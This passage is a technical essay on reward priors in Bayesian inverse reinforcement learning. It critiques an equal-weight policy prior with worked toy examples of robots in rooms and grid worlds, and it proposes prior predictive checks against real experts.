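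The method of inference can matter more than any of these differences. In the 64-cell grids, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues also tested AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's faster approximate method. Planning with AVRIL's mean reward scored −22.2, worse than acting at random, while ValueWalk scored 75.4 from the same demonstrations. AVRIL has a setting that controls how closely the inferred rewards must agree with the inferred action values. If this setting is too low, the reward estimates fall back to the prior even where the expert has demonstrated what to do.

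## Can a prior give every policy equal weight?

A flat prior fixes the weight of every reward, and this determines the weight of every policy. A learner can instead choose a weight for each policy and spread it over the rewards that explain that policy. If the expert is optimal and each action has its own reward, this works for any choice of weights, including equal ones, because every deterministic policy has a feasible set with positive volume. But equal weights don't determine the whole prior, because a policy's weight can be spread over its rewards in many ways.

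### Policies first, rewards second

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, worked in this order for a different reason. They wanted to learn from several demonstrators with different tasks or preferences, and they found the Boltzmann formula awkward and hard to justify as a description of all of them. They thought it more natural to state how close to optimal a demonstrator is likely to be. Their construction has four steps:

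1. Choose a prior ξ over policies and update it on the demonstrations. This needs only the probability that each policy gives to the observed actions, so rewards play no part yet.
2. Choose a prior over ε, a limit on how much value the demonstrator's policy loses compared with the best one.
3. For each policy π and each ε, find the set R_ε(π) of rewards under which π loses less than ε from every state.
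4. Spread the policy's weight over that set in proportion to a base weighting λ of rewards, such as the flat prior.

The last step gives any set B of rewards the probability

ψ(B | ε, π) = λ(B ∩ R_ε(π)) / λ(R_ε(π)).

The division stops the size of a policy's set from affecting the policy's total weight. In the rooms with the one-way door, with two buttons in each room, γ close to 1 and ε close to zero, the sets of the two "stay" policies each fill 1/6 of the box, and those of the two "leave" policies each fill 1/3. If ξ gives all four policies 1/4, the rewards in the smaller sets get twice the density of those in the larger ones. This is the reweighted flat prior that made the robot stay in room 1 on short-horizon tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf did not discuss equal weights, but let ξ express any belief about the demonstrator's policy.

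With a larger ε, the sets overlap, so a reward no longer determines a single policy. In one room with two buttons and γ = 0.9, always pressing the first button loses less than 1 as long as the second button's reward exceeds the first's by less than 0.1. About a tenth of the rewards in the box then fit both "always first" and "always second".

The method needs the size of R_ε(π) for each sampled policy, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf get by counting over a finite list of rewards. For K sampled policies and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected error in the estimated values is at most

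(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K).

With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 policies, this is 0.35, on a scale where values go up to 10. The guarantee does not cover continuous rewards. For those, the learner must sample a list of rewards, which can easily miss a small feasible set. With 99 buttons in room 2 and a patient robot, each "stay" policy is optimal for one random reward in 9,900, so a list of 10,000 rewards would contain about one example for each of these policies.

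In experiments on a chain of states, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found this method much more efficient with long demonstrations than drawing rewards and Boltzmann parameters from a prior. It increased computing time by a constant factor. They did not compare different choices of ξ.

### Bounds on values instead of rewards

Lazzati and Metelli avoid the counting by choosing a region of rewards in which every policy's volume has a formula. They start from the identity that describes the feasible set of an optimal expert:

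r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) + A(s,a).

With |S| states and |A| actions, each reward in a policy's feasible set corresponds to |S| values and |S|(|A| − 1) advantages, one for each action that the policy avoids. These numbers can therefore serve as coordinates in place of the rewards. The simplest region to try puts the same bounds on them for every policy:

−C₁ ≤ V(s) ≤ C₁ and −C₂ ≤ A(s,a) ≤ 0,

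where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants.

Every policy now has the same volume in the new coordinates, but a uniform prior over rewards depends on volume in the space of rewards. Converting from one to the other stretches some policies' regions more than others. For a robot behind the one-way door that presses "stay" in both rooms, the conversion is

"stay" in room 1: (1 − γ)V(1)

"leave" in room 1: V(1) − γV(2) + A(1)

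"stay" in room 2: (1 − γ)V(2)

"leave" in room 2: (1 − γ)V(2) + A(2),

where A(1) and A(2) are the advantages of the two "leave" buttons. Each advantage appears in only one reward, with a coefficient of 1, so it doesn't change the volume. The stretching comes entirely from the actions that the policy takes, whose rewards are (I − γP)V. Here I is the identity matrix and P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy. The volume is therefore multiplied by the determinant det(I − γP), which is always positive. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for any environment and any deterministic policy.

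If the robot stays in room 1, P is the identity matrix and the determinant is (1 − γ)². If it leaves, the rows of I − γP are (1, −γ) and (0, 1 − γ), and the determinant is 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the shared bounds give each "leave" policy ten times the volume of each "stay" policy. The flat prior's ratio is 1.9, so this first attempt makes the bias worse. The robot collects a reward for staying at every step, so that reward cannot exceed 0.1C₁ without pushing the value of room 1 past its bound. It collects a reward for leaving only once, so that reward can be as large as 1.9C₁.

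Lazzati and Metelli correct this by giving each policy its own bound on values, C₁k, with

k = det(I − γP)^(−1/|S|).

Multiplying the range of each of the |S| values by k multiplies the volume by k^|S|, which is 1/det(I − γP). The volume in the space of rewards is then

det(I − γP) × (2C₁k)^|S| × C₂^(|S|(|A|−1)) = 2^|S| C₁^|S| C₂^(|S|(|A|−1)),

which no longer depends on the policy. For the one-way door with γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

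| In room 1 | Determinant | Volume with shared bounds | k | Volume with rescaled bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stay" | 0.01 | 0.04 C₁²C₂² | 10 | 4 C₁²C₂² |
| "leave" | 0.1 | 0.4 C₁²C₂² | 3.16 | 4 C₁²C₂² |

The choice of button in room 2 makes no difference, because both buttons keep the robot there. The equal-weight prior is uniform over the region made up of the four policies' pieces, so it gives each policy a probability of 1/4.

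In the original rooms, where "leave" works in both directions, the night guard's policy of walking back and forth has a determinant of 1 − γ² = 0.19 and also gets 1/4 of the prior's weight. This requires a separate reward for each button, because if rewards depend only on the room, no bound on values can give the guard's policy any weight.

Equal volumes can also be obtained by rescaling the bound on advantages instead of the bound on values. This alternative prior keeps C₁ fixed and multiplies C₂ by 10 for the "stay" policies and by 3.16 for the "leave" policies. Suppose the expert starts in room 2 and always presses "stay". The mean rewards in room 1 are then −0.79C₂ for "stay" and −2.5C₂ for "leave" under the alternative prior, while Lazzati and Metelli's prior gives both buttons the same mean. If the robot starts in room 1 of the unchanged rooms, it stays under the alternative prior when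 the discount factor of its task is below 0.68, but leaves under Lazzati and Metelli's prior for any discount factor above zero. (The alternative and its results are new calculations.) Both priors give every policy exactly 1/4, so requiring equal weights is not enough to determine what the robot should do.

### How close is the new region to the old box?

Lazzati and Metelli want their region to resemble the flat prior's box. They state in their preprint that the region contains the box if the constants C₁ and C₂ are large enough, and that a larger box contains the region. For an optimal expert, they require both constants to be at least (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 when γ = 0.9.

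That condition on C₂ is slightly too weak. The proof limits advantages to 1/(1 − γ), which is the right limit for a value, but an advantage is the difference between two values and can be twice as large. Suppose the reward is 1 for staying in room 1 and −1 for every other action. Staying has value 10, and leaving has value −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, so the advantage of leaving is −20. This reward is in the box but not in the region with C₂ = 19. Requiring C₂ ≥ 2/(1 − γ) fixes this both here and in the Boltzmann version, for which the preprint requires only C₂ ≥ 1/(1 − γ). The proof of equal volumes doesn't use this condition, so it still holds.

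The new prior's region can be much larger than the box it contains. For the one-way rooms with γ = 0.9, the smallest constants that work are C₁ = √10 and C₂ = 20. The region then has a volume of 64,000, 4,000 times that of the box, so the flat prior gives zero probability to nearly all the rewards that the new prior allows.

The prior also gives equal weights only in the environment it was built for. Lazzati and Metelli show this with two rooms where the robot has two buttons in room 1 and one in room 2, and no button moves it. Their prior for these rooms makes each button in room 1 optimal with probability 1/2. If the "leave" button is repaired so that it takes the robot to room 2, their formulas imply that staying in room 1 is optimal for only 1/3 of the same rewards, with γ close to 1, C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2. The share falls towards 1/4 as C₂ grows. Getting 1/2 again would require a different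 prior, built for the repaired rooms.

### Experts who vary their actions

For a soft-optimal expert, the term A(s,a) in the identity is λ log π(a|s). The policy fixes this term, so only the |S| values can vary. The feasible sets of different policies are then parallel slices through the space of rewards. If the same bound C₁ on values applies to all of them, the sets have the same size and shape. Lazzati and Metelli therefore don't use the factor k here.

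In one room with two buttons, every slice covers a length of 2(1 − γ)C₁ in the second button's reward. With γ = 0.9 and C₁ = 10, the length is 2 both for an expert who presses the first button half the time and for one who presses it a third of the time. Under the flat prior, the lengths for these two experts were 2 and 1.31.

The bound on advantages now limits how decisive an expert can be. Let π_min be the smallest probability that the expert gives to any action. That action has an advantage of λ log π_min, so the expert's slice lies in the region only if

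C₂ ≥ λ log(1/π_min).

For a Boltzmann expert, the advantage is β log(π(a|s)/max π(·|s)). The preprint by Lazzati and Metelli gives the condition C₂ ≥ β log(1/(|A|π_min)), which is too weak. For example, an expert with β = 1 might press one of two buttons with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The condition allows C₂ = log 5 ≈ 1.61, but the less likely button has an advantage of −log 9 ≈ −2.20. The expert's slice is therefore outside the region, and the prior rules the expert out completely.

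The error comes from using the fact that the most likely action has a probability of at least 1/|A|. This gives a lower bound on the gap between the two actions, but the proof needs an upper bound. The condition C₂ ≥ β log(1/π_min) is always sufficient, and the threshold is 2.30 in this example.

### Equal slices, unequal probabilities

Equal slices do not make all policies equally likely, because there are infinitely many slices and each has probability zero. The probability that an expert's policy falls in a given range also depends on how closely the slices are packed. The calculations below are new and do not appear in Lazzati and Metelli's paper.

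Take again the soft-optimal expert with two buttons in one room, who presses the first with probability p. The difference between the two rewards is λ times the log-odds of the first button, so the distance between two slices is proportional to the difference between their log-odds. As all slices have the same length, a uniform prior over the region is uniform in the log-odds. But the same step in log-odds covers a much smaller range of p when the expert is decisive: one unit takes p from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.95 to 0.98. The density of p is the derivative of the log-odds,

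density of p ∝ 1/(p(1 − p)),

which is smallest at p = 1/2 and grows without limit towards 0 and 1. Its total would be infinite if C₂ did not cut it off at π_min and 1 − π_min. The table compares this density with two others for λ = 1. The last column gives the probability, after the learner has seen a single press, that the expert will press the same button next time.

| Prior | p between 1/3 and 2/3 | One button pressed more than 88% of the time | Next press is the same |
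|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over rewards in the box | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Flat over p | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Equal slices, π_min = 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Equal slices, π_min = 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Unlike the flat prior over rewards, the equal-slice prior favours experts who nearly always press the same button. Lazzati and Metelli call the condition on C₂ mild because the learner can choose C₂ freely. The condition is mild if the aim is only to include a particular expert, but a larger C₂ also moves probability towards nearly deterministic experts.

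With more than one state, the determinant also returns. For soft-optimal experts, changing coordinates from rewards to values and action probabilities gives

density of π ∝ det(I − γP) × Π 1/π(a|s),

where Π multiplies over all states and actions. For Boltzmann experts the formula is the same, except that P describes the moves made by always taking the expert's most likely action. In both cases the bound on values is the same for every policy, so nothing cancels the determinant.

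Lazzati and Metelli's region for Boltzmann experts is the first attempt described above, with shared bounds on values and advantages. In the one-way rooms with γ = 0.9, rewards that make "leave" the better button in room 1 take up ten times as much of the region's volume as rewards that make "stay" better. The prior probability that a Boltzmann expert prefers to leave is therefore 10/11, or 91%. Although this prior is meant to remove bias, it is more biased on this question than the flat prior it replaces, which gives 65%. For a soft-optimal expert with π_min = 0.01, the probability of pressing "leave" more often than "stay" is 79%.

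This is harmless once the expert's policy is known, because the density then cancels. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms also avoid the problem, because they estimate the policy from how often the expert takes each action and use those frequencies directly in the formula for the mean reward. But a learner that had only a few demonstrations and used the region as a Bayesian prior would start with these odds.

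Such a learner can correct the density by multiplying the prior at each reward by

Π π(a|s) / det(I − γP),

where π is the policy that the reward implies. The induced policy distribution is then flat over action probabilities. The learner also no longer needs the cut-off, because the correction makes the weights of extreme rewards small enough to have a finite total. But a prior that is flat over probabilities is still a choice of variable.

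### Unequal weights on purpose

Lazzati and Metelli give a version of their prior for optimal experts that lets someone choose a probability q(π) for each deterministic policy. Every reward in their region then gets a density proportional to the q(π) of its optimal policy. Each policy's piece of the region has the same volume, so the induced policy distribution is exactly q. The prior matches real experts if q is how often they show each policy, but someone still has to estimate q.

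The mean reward follows from two averages. Within each policy's piece, the values average zero, because their bounds are symmetric, and the advantage of each avoided action averages −C₂/2. The mean reward of action a in state s is therefore −C₂/2 times the probability that the policy avoids a there. Adding C₂/2 to every reward and dividing by C₂/2 does not change which policy is best, and leaves

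r̄(s,a) = the probability under q that a policy takes action a in state s, given that it agrees with the expert in the visited states.

With equal weights, these are the mean rewards of 1, 0 and 1/|A| used earlier, which Lazzati and Metelli derive in their main theorem. Other weights change the mean rewards only in the unvisited states.

For unvisited states, the preprint's formula for general q mistakenly adds up the probabilities of the policies that do not take the action, rather than those that do. With equal weights and five actions, this would give each action a mean reward of 4/5, whereas the main theorem gives 1/5. With unequal weights, the mistake reverses the order of the actions. Suppose an expert stays in room 2 and, under q, 90% of such experts would also stay in room 1. The mean rewards in room 1 should be 0.9 for "stay" and 0.1 for "leave", but the printed formula swaps them.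 The proof contains the correct expression just before its final rescaling.

A prior that gives every deterministic policy equal weight assumes that an expert's choice in one state is independent of its choices in all the others. Even if an expert moved right in 99 cells of the 10-by-10 grid, the prior would still give each of the five actions a probability of 1/5 in the last cell.

A small change in q removes this independence. Suppose one expert in ten picks a single action at random and uses it in every cell, while the other nine follow policies drawn with equal weights. Before any demonstration, "right" has a probability of 1/5 in every cell, exactly as it does with equal weights. If the learner then sees an expert move right in three different cells, the probability that this expert is the consistent kind is

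(0.1 × 1/5) / (0.1 × 1/5 + 0.9 × (1/5)³) = 0.74.

The mean reward for moving right in an unvisited cell therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.79, while under equal weights it would stay at 0.2.

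## Is the behaviour learned under equal weights more reliable?

A learner with the equal-weight prior can compute its mean reward from the expert's actions alone. The terms in V average zero, because Lazzati and Metelli bound the values symmetrically, and the transition probabilities drop out with them. Only the average advantages are left. A soft-optimal or Boltzmann expert's policy fixes the advantages, so there is nothing to average. After rescaling, the mean rewards are:

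| Assumed expert | Mean reward of action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes a, 0 if the expert avoids it, 1/\|A\| if the expert never visits s |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann | log( π(a\|s) / max π(·\|s) ) |

For the Boltzmann expert from the opening example, who wants to be in room 2, the mean reward is exactly the habit reward, which is 0 for the likelier button in each room and −0.9 and −1.9 for the other two buttons. The expert was acting on the destination reward, but the two rewards differ only in V, which averages out.

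The soft-optimal formula is older than the equal-weight prior. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine discussed log π as a reward for imitation and showed that it can cause errors in new environments. They narrowed the set of feasible rewards by adding assumptions, mainly that the reward depends only on the state. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this earlier work, but argue that log π is the right choice for a learner who can't make such assumptions, because it minimises the average error. A robot that plans with log π will still make the same errors.

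Later work supports the same conclusion. *BC-IRL* (2023) reports that maximum-entropy methods learn rewards that overfit the demonstrations and give little guidance in states the demonstrations don't cover. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier guarantees that learned rewards transfer required two experts with the same reward but different transition dynamics.

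### How much data do the estimates need?

For an optimal expert, the learner's only possible mistake is to miss a state that the expert sometimes visits.

Suppose the expert visits 20 states, and each recorded trajectory has at least a 10% chance of passing through any one of them. The chance that N trajectories all miss a given state is at most 0.9^N, so the chance that they miss at least one of the 20 is at most 20 × 0.9^N. This falls below 5% at N = 57. Lazzati and Metelli use a slightly looser formula,

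N ≥ log( number of visited states / δ ) / p_min,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and p_min is the chance of passing through the rarest state. It gives 60 trajectories. They also require each trajectory to have at least as many steps as the environment has states, which is enough for it to reach any state the expert can visit. With that much data, the learner's estimate of the mean reward is exactly right with 95% probability.

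Experts who vary their actions require far more data. The learner estimates each probability by how often the expert chose the action on its first visit to the state in each trajectory. It also sets a floor π′_min under the estimates, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. To get every entry of the soft-optimal mean reward within ε, the published bound is

N ≥ 16 log²(4|S||A|/δ) / (p_min ε² π′_min).

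With 20 states, five actions, ε = 0.1, a floor of 0.01 and the other numbers as before, this comes to about 130 million trajectories. The preprint's proof supports only a weaker bound, with π′_min squared, which would require 13 billion. An error in a probability can grow by a factor of 1/π′_min when the learner takes the logarithm, and the proof leaves out one of the two factors of 1/π′_min that result. A sharper inequality that uses the small variance of rare events would give the published rate, though perhaps with a different constant.

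Both figures are worst-case guarantees. A normal approximation suggests that about 1.2 million trajectories would be enough, since the learner would then see a 1%-probability action about 1,200 times even in the rarest state. That is still 20,000 times as many as are needed when the expert is optimal.

Once the entries are within ε, every policy's total in the target environment is within ε/(1 − γ′) of its total under the exact mean reward. (The preprint has γ here instead of the target's discount factor γ′.) This limits the error from having too little data, but not the distance between the mean reward and the expert's true reward. Sixty trajectories may be enough to compute the optimal expert's mean reward exactly, and more data would not change it.

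### The grid simulations

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on their 10-by-10 grid. The target environment reverses the arrows but leaves the action of standing still unchanged. They give the learner the expert's exact policy in the cells the expert visits, so the simulations examine which mean reward to choose rather than how to estimate it.

The paper mainly compares the mean reward with occupancy matching, which looks for the policy whose discounted frequencies of states and actions in the target environment are as close as possible to the expert's in the demonstration environment. For an optimal expert who moves right for a few steps and then stops, the two methods produce policies that the paper calls "quite similar" at discount factors of 0.7 and 0.95. The main difference is that occupancy matching gives more weight to the cells where the expert spent more time, while the mean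 reward treats all visited cells alike.

A small calculation shows what drives the behaviour. Suppose the expert presses "right" in three cells and stands still in the fourth, and the learner starts in the first cell, away from the walls. Pressing "right" now earns 1 but moves the learner left, out of the demonstrated cells. It can then step back for 0.2 and start again. Alternatively, it can walk to the fourth cell, earning nothing on the way, and stand still there for a reward of 1 per step. The totals are:

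pacing at the start: (1 + 0.2γ′)/(1 − γ′²)

walking to the fourth cell: γ′³/(1 − γ′)

At γ′ = 0.7, these are 2.24 and 1.14, so the learner paces back and forth. At γ′ = 0.95, they are 12.2 and 17.1, so it walks.

The patient learner ends up where the expert did because standing still is the only demonstrated action it can repeat without leaving the demonstrated cells, not because it has worked out the expert's goal. If the target environment had also swapped "stand still" with "up", the demonstrated button would no longer keep the learner in the fourth cell, and it would gain nothing by walking there. The simulated target is an easy test because it leaves unchanged the one action that the expert repeats forever.

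Other simulations use an expert that varies its actions. When the learner starts outside the cells this expert visits, it heads for any of them, while a learner using occupancy matching heads for those the expert visited most. If an obstacle is in the way, the occupancy-matching learner goes around it at a discount factor of 0.9. The learner with the soft-optimal mean reward goes to closer cells instead, and goes around the obstacle only when the discount factor rises to 0.99.

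The learned behaviour returns to familiar cells largely because of the floor on the probabilities. The simulations set this floor at one in a million, which gives every action in an unvisited cell a reward of about −13.8. But the formulas for the mean reward assume that the expert visits every state. Soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts give every action some probability, so on this grid they would eventually visit every cell. The simulated expert never visits some cells, so it is neither type of expert.

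Averaging over the policies that the expert might follow in an unseen state would give a milder penalty. In a room with two buttons that both keep the robot there, with λ = 1 and the same cut-off, the average of log π is about −3.5. (This figure is a new calculation, as are the other results for the two rooms below.)

Judged by eye, two simple baselines do worse. The first copies the expert's actions in cells the expert visited and acts at random elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli call the resulting behaviour "quite meaningless". The second plans with an arbitrary feasible reward, and its behaviour is largely unrelated to the expert's.

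The second baseline, as the preprint describes it, draws the advantages of the avoided actions uniformly between −0.5 and +0.5. But a reward is feasible only if no avoided action is better than the expert's in any visited cell. With four avoided actions per cell, the chance of this is 1 in 16 for one visited cell and 1 in 65,536 for four. If the simulation followed this description, its "feasible" reward was almost certainly not feasible, so we can learn little from the comparison about planning with a feasible reward.

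The larger gap is that the preprint's simulations include no learner with a flat prior and no expert with a known reward, so they can't show whether equal weights lose less value than the prior they are meant to replace. The resemblance to occupancy matching doesn't settle this, because that method also aims to reproduce the expert's actions without inferring their purpose. Like the preprint, the abstract of the 2026 conference version presents the simulations as an illustration of how the learned behaviour relates to the expert's.

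Lazzati and Metelli explain that they leave out earlier Bayesian methods because the comparison would be unfair. If they drew experts' rewards from the new prior, they would put those methods, which must approximate the mean by sampling, at a disadvantage in both speed and accuracy. That is a good reason not to compare the algorithms, but it leaves the priors untested.

Kim and colleagues used a related idea to choose among the rewards that fit several imperfect demonstrators. They report better results than their baselines on grid worlds and in fine-tuning a language model. But the baselines use the demonstrations differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of equal weights either.

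### An expert who has shown every state

If the expert has visited every state and the learner faces no additional constraints, we no longer need a simulation to determine the outcome. The optimal expert's mean reward gives the expert's action 1 in every state, and no action gets more. A learner that always takes the expert's action therefore gets the highest possible reward at every step, whichever states it reaches. The same reasoning applies to the Boltzmann version, where the expert's most likely action gets the highest reward, which is 0. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in both cases the learner repeats these actions in any target environment, with any transitions and any discount factor.

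They describe this as transferring the optimal policy to the new environment, but copying would do the same, and learning a reward was meant to improve on copying. In the rewired room of the opening example, the equal-weight learner presses "leave" for ever and remains in room 1, like the robot that planned with the habit reward. The method can differ from copying only if some states are unvisited or if a constraint rules out the copied actions. It has a real advantage under constraints, since a planner can look for the best permitted behaviour, while a copied policy may break the rules.

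Occupancy matching looked very similar on the grid but behaves quite differently here. If the expert starts in room 1 with γ = 0.9, it spends 10% of its discounted time pressing "leave" there and 90% pressing "stay" in room 2. The learner has to reach room 2 to stay close to these frequencies in the rewired rooms. The closest policy presses "leave" in room 1 with probability 0.53 and "stay" otherwise, and then remains in room 2. If the destination reward is the true one, this policy collects 8.1 of the possible 9.

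The robot also goes to room 2 under a flat prior. In the original rooms, where "leave" works in both directions, and with γ close to 1, the expert's policy is optimal when the reward for staying in room 2 exceeds both the reward for staying in room 1 and the average of the two "leave" rewards. Averaging over this part of the box gives the first row of the table.

| Mean reward | "stay" in room 1 | "leave" in room 1 | "stay" in room 2 | "leave" in room 2 |
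|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | −4/17 | −2/17 | 9/17 | −2/17 |
| Equal-weight prior | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After someone crosses the wires in room 1, the flat-prior learner moves to room 2 for any discount factor above 2/13, while the equal-weight learner never moves there.

As with the expert who never entered room 2, the places where an expert spends its time count as evidence of what it wants under the flat prior but not under the equal-weight prior. Some experts care more about what they do than where they are. A pharmacist who checks every prescription twice should go on doing so in a shop with a different layout. But a delivery driver's actions matter only because of where they lead, so equal weights discard the most useful part of the evidence.

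The mean reward also hides how uncertain the advice is. Suppose the expert's reward really does come from the equal-weight prior, with C₁ = C₂ = 20 and both discount factors at 0.9. In the rewired rooms, moving to room 2 and staying there beats remaining in room 1 by

9.9 × (V(2) − V(1)) + A,

where A is the advantage of "stay" in room 1. For this expert's policy, each value can be anything between −63 and +63. The difference therefore averages −10, which is why the learner stays put, but its standard deviation is about 511. Remaining in room 1 is the better choice with a probability of just 51%. For the flat prior, with both discount factors close to 1, moving to room 2 is better with a probability of 85%.

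The soft-optimal version doesn't always copy the expert, because even the expert's most likely action has a negative reward unless the expert always takes it. Suppose the expert presses one button in room 1 with probability 0.99, and presses the two buttons in room 2 equally often. The best reward available is −0.01 per step in room 1 and −0.69 in room 2. If the target environment lets the robot stay in either room, staying in room 1 is worth −0.1 at γ′ = 0.9, and staying in room 2 is worth −6.9. The robot therefore chooses the room where the expert was more decisive, even if the expert was decisive there only because the other button was dangerous.

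### The same weights, the opposite behaviour

So far the equal-weight prior has had values centred on zero. Equal weights don't require this. If we replace the bounds −C₁k ≤ V(s) ≤ C₁k with

c(s) − C₁k ≤ V(s) ≤ c(s) + C₁k,

where c(s) is any number for each state, the bounds are as far apart as before. Each policy's region of rewards moves without changing size, so every policy keeps exactly the same volume. The mean reward changes by

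c(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)c(s′).

This is potential shaping, so it does not change the best policy in the demonstration environment, but it can have a large effect in the target environment.

Take the rooms with the one-way door, with γ = 0.9 and C₂ = 2, and an expert who presses "stay" in both. Now raise the centre for room 1 from 0 to 3 and leave room 2 at 0:

| Mean reward before rescaling | "stay" in room 1 | "leave" in room 1 | "stay" in room 2 | "leave" in room 2 |
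|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values centred on 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Values centred on 3 and 0 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Next, the two buttons in room 1 swap effects and the robot starts there, again with a discount factor of 0.9. Pressing "stay" now takes it to room 2, and pressing "leave" keeps it in room 1. With the first mean reward, pressing "stay" is worth 0 and pressing "leave" forever is worth −10, so the robot goes to room 2. With the second, pressing "stay" is worth 0.3 and pressing "leave" forever is worth 20, so the robot remains in room 1. Both priors give every policy in the demonstration environment a weight of exactly 1/4.

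The shift can be small compared with the range of values. When C₁ = C₂ = 20, the region is large enough to contain the flat prior's whole box, and the values for this expert's policy can lie anywhere between −200 and +200. Moving the centre for room 1 by 10.1, about 5% of the distance from the centre to the edge, is enough to reverse the robot's choice.

One might object that the shifted prior favours room 1 for no reason, whereas a prior centred on zero treats the rooms alike. Lazzati and Metelli list being centred on the zero reward among the attractive properties of the flat prior, and they prove that the overall mean of their own prior is also zero after rescaling.

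A prior can also have that balance and still lead to the opposite behaviour. Take the earlier example of the rooms where "leave" works in both directions, with C₁ = C₂ = 20 and γ = 0.9. For the policy of going to room 2 and staying there, we centre the values on 18 in room 1 and 20 in room 2, as if staying in room 2 gave a reward of 2 per step. For the policy of going to room 1 and staying there, we centre them on 20 and 18. The other two policies stay centred on zero. Every policy still has the same volume, the region still contains the box, and the overall mean reward is the same for all four buttons, so it is also zero after rescaling.

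Now show the learner an expert who goes to room 2 and stays there, and cross the wires in room 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the totals under the two mean rewards, before rescaling, are:

| Prior | Move to room 2 and stay there | Remain in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy's values centred on zero | −10 | 0 |
| Values centred higher where the policy settles | 9.8 | 0 |

The first learner presses the same button as the expert, and the second goes where the expert went. Neither equal weights nor a zero overall mean determines which behaviour is learned. That depends on an assumption about how an expert's values relate to its policy, which needs separate justification.

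### A tool or a belief?

Lazzati and Metelli anticipate part of this criticism. They concede that it may look odd to use a different prior for each environment and each model of behaviour, since an expert's reward presumably doesn't depend on which model the learner chooses. They answer that the prior is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the expert. It replaces the loss, which the learner can't compute, with an average that gives all the relevant policies equal weight. This average is less optimistic than the best-case rule and less cautious than the worst-case rule.

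This is a reasonable defence of the method as a rule of thumb. The rule is fast, requires no model of the demonstration environment, and gives the right behaviour there if the model of the expert is correct. People often optimise a convenient substitute for a quantity they can't measure, but they need some reason to think the substitute tracks their real aim, such as a guarantee about the real loss or good test results. The method has such a guarantee in the demonstration environment. In a changed environment, the average loss is informative about the real loss only to the extent that the weights reflect which rewards experts are likely to have, and people who defend the method as a rule of thumb have given up the claim that they do.

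The defence also weakens the case against the flat prior. Lazzati and Metelli object that a flat prior encodes knowledge the learner doesn't have, because it makes some policies more probable than others. If weights are only a tool, users of the flat prior can defend it in the same way. If weights should reflect what the learner knows, users of the equal-weight prior must justify its assumptions too, including the assumption that an expert's destination is no evidence of what the expert values.

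The weights are also not equal in the target environment, where the learner has to act and the loss arises. In the earlier example of the repaired "leave" button, they stopped being equal once the button worked.

It might seem that a simulation with known rewards could settle which prior is more reliable, but the answer depends on where the simulated experts come from. Because a policy's total is linear in the reward, its average over many experts with the same policy equals its total under their mean reward. The two learners in the rewired rooms, with γ′ = 0.9, would therefore score as follows:

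| Source of the experts' rewards | Flat-prior learner, moves to room 2 | Equal-weight learner, remains in room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, γ close to 1 | 4.5 | −1.2 |
| Equal-weight prior, γ = 0.9 and C₂ = 20 | −10 | 0 |

Each learner does better than the other when the experts' rewards come from its own prior, as the average-case rule guarantees. We can compare scores only within a row, because the two priors put rewards on different scales. A test of which prior leads to more reliable behaviour would need experts whose rewards came from neither prior.

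## How can a reward prior be checked against real experts?

We can check a reward prior against records of what real experts do, even though we can't observe their rewards. The prior and a model of behaviour together assign a probability to everything an expert might do, and we compare those probabilities with the records. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) cites a 1980 paper by George Box for the method.

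In *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) checked their priors by simulating data from them. They modelled global air pollution using satellite estimates and 2,980 ground monitors. Vague priors of a kind sometimes recommended produced impossible pollution levels. Tighter priors, based on the assumption that the satellite estimates were roughly right, still allowed readings above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, so they weren't very restrictive. The flat prior over rewards has a similar problem, since its effect on behaviour appears only after planning.

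For inverse reinforcement learning, the check would go as follows:

1. Choose features of behaviour, such as where the expert stops, how random its actions are and which states it visits. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends also deciding which values would count as extreme before running any simulations.
2. Draw a reward from the prior.
3. Solve for the policy that an expert with this reward would follow in the environment where the real experts were recorded.
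4. Simulate a recording of the same length and compute its features.
5. Repeat this many times, and compare the results with the features of the real experts.

The recorded experts should not include the one the learner wants to learn from, or the same data would count twice.

Take the rooms with the one-way door and 99 buttons in room 2. Suppose we have records of 20 patient experts who started in room 1, and two of them stayed there. Under the flat prior, each expert stays with probability 1%, so the chance of seeing two or more stay is 1.7%. If all 198 policies have equal weight, each expert stays with probability 1/2, and the chance of seeing two or fewer stay is 0.02%. The records therefore count against both priors. (This calculation is new, as are the others for the two rooms below.)

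The 20 records must come from 20 different experts, because 20 records of one expert all come from the same reward and so count as a single draw from the prior.

A failed check also doesn't show whether the prior or the model of behaviour is wrong. With λ = 1, no soft-optimal expert with rewards in the box presses one of two equivalent buttons more than 88% of the time. If real experts do, we could double the width of the box or halve λ, and either change would have exactly the same effect on the policies.

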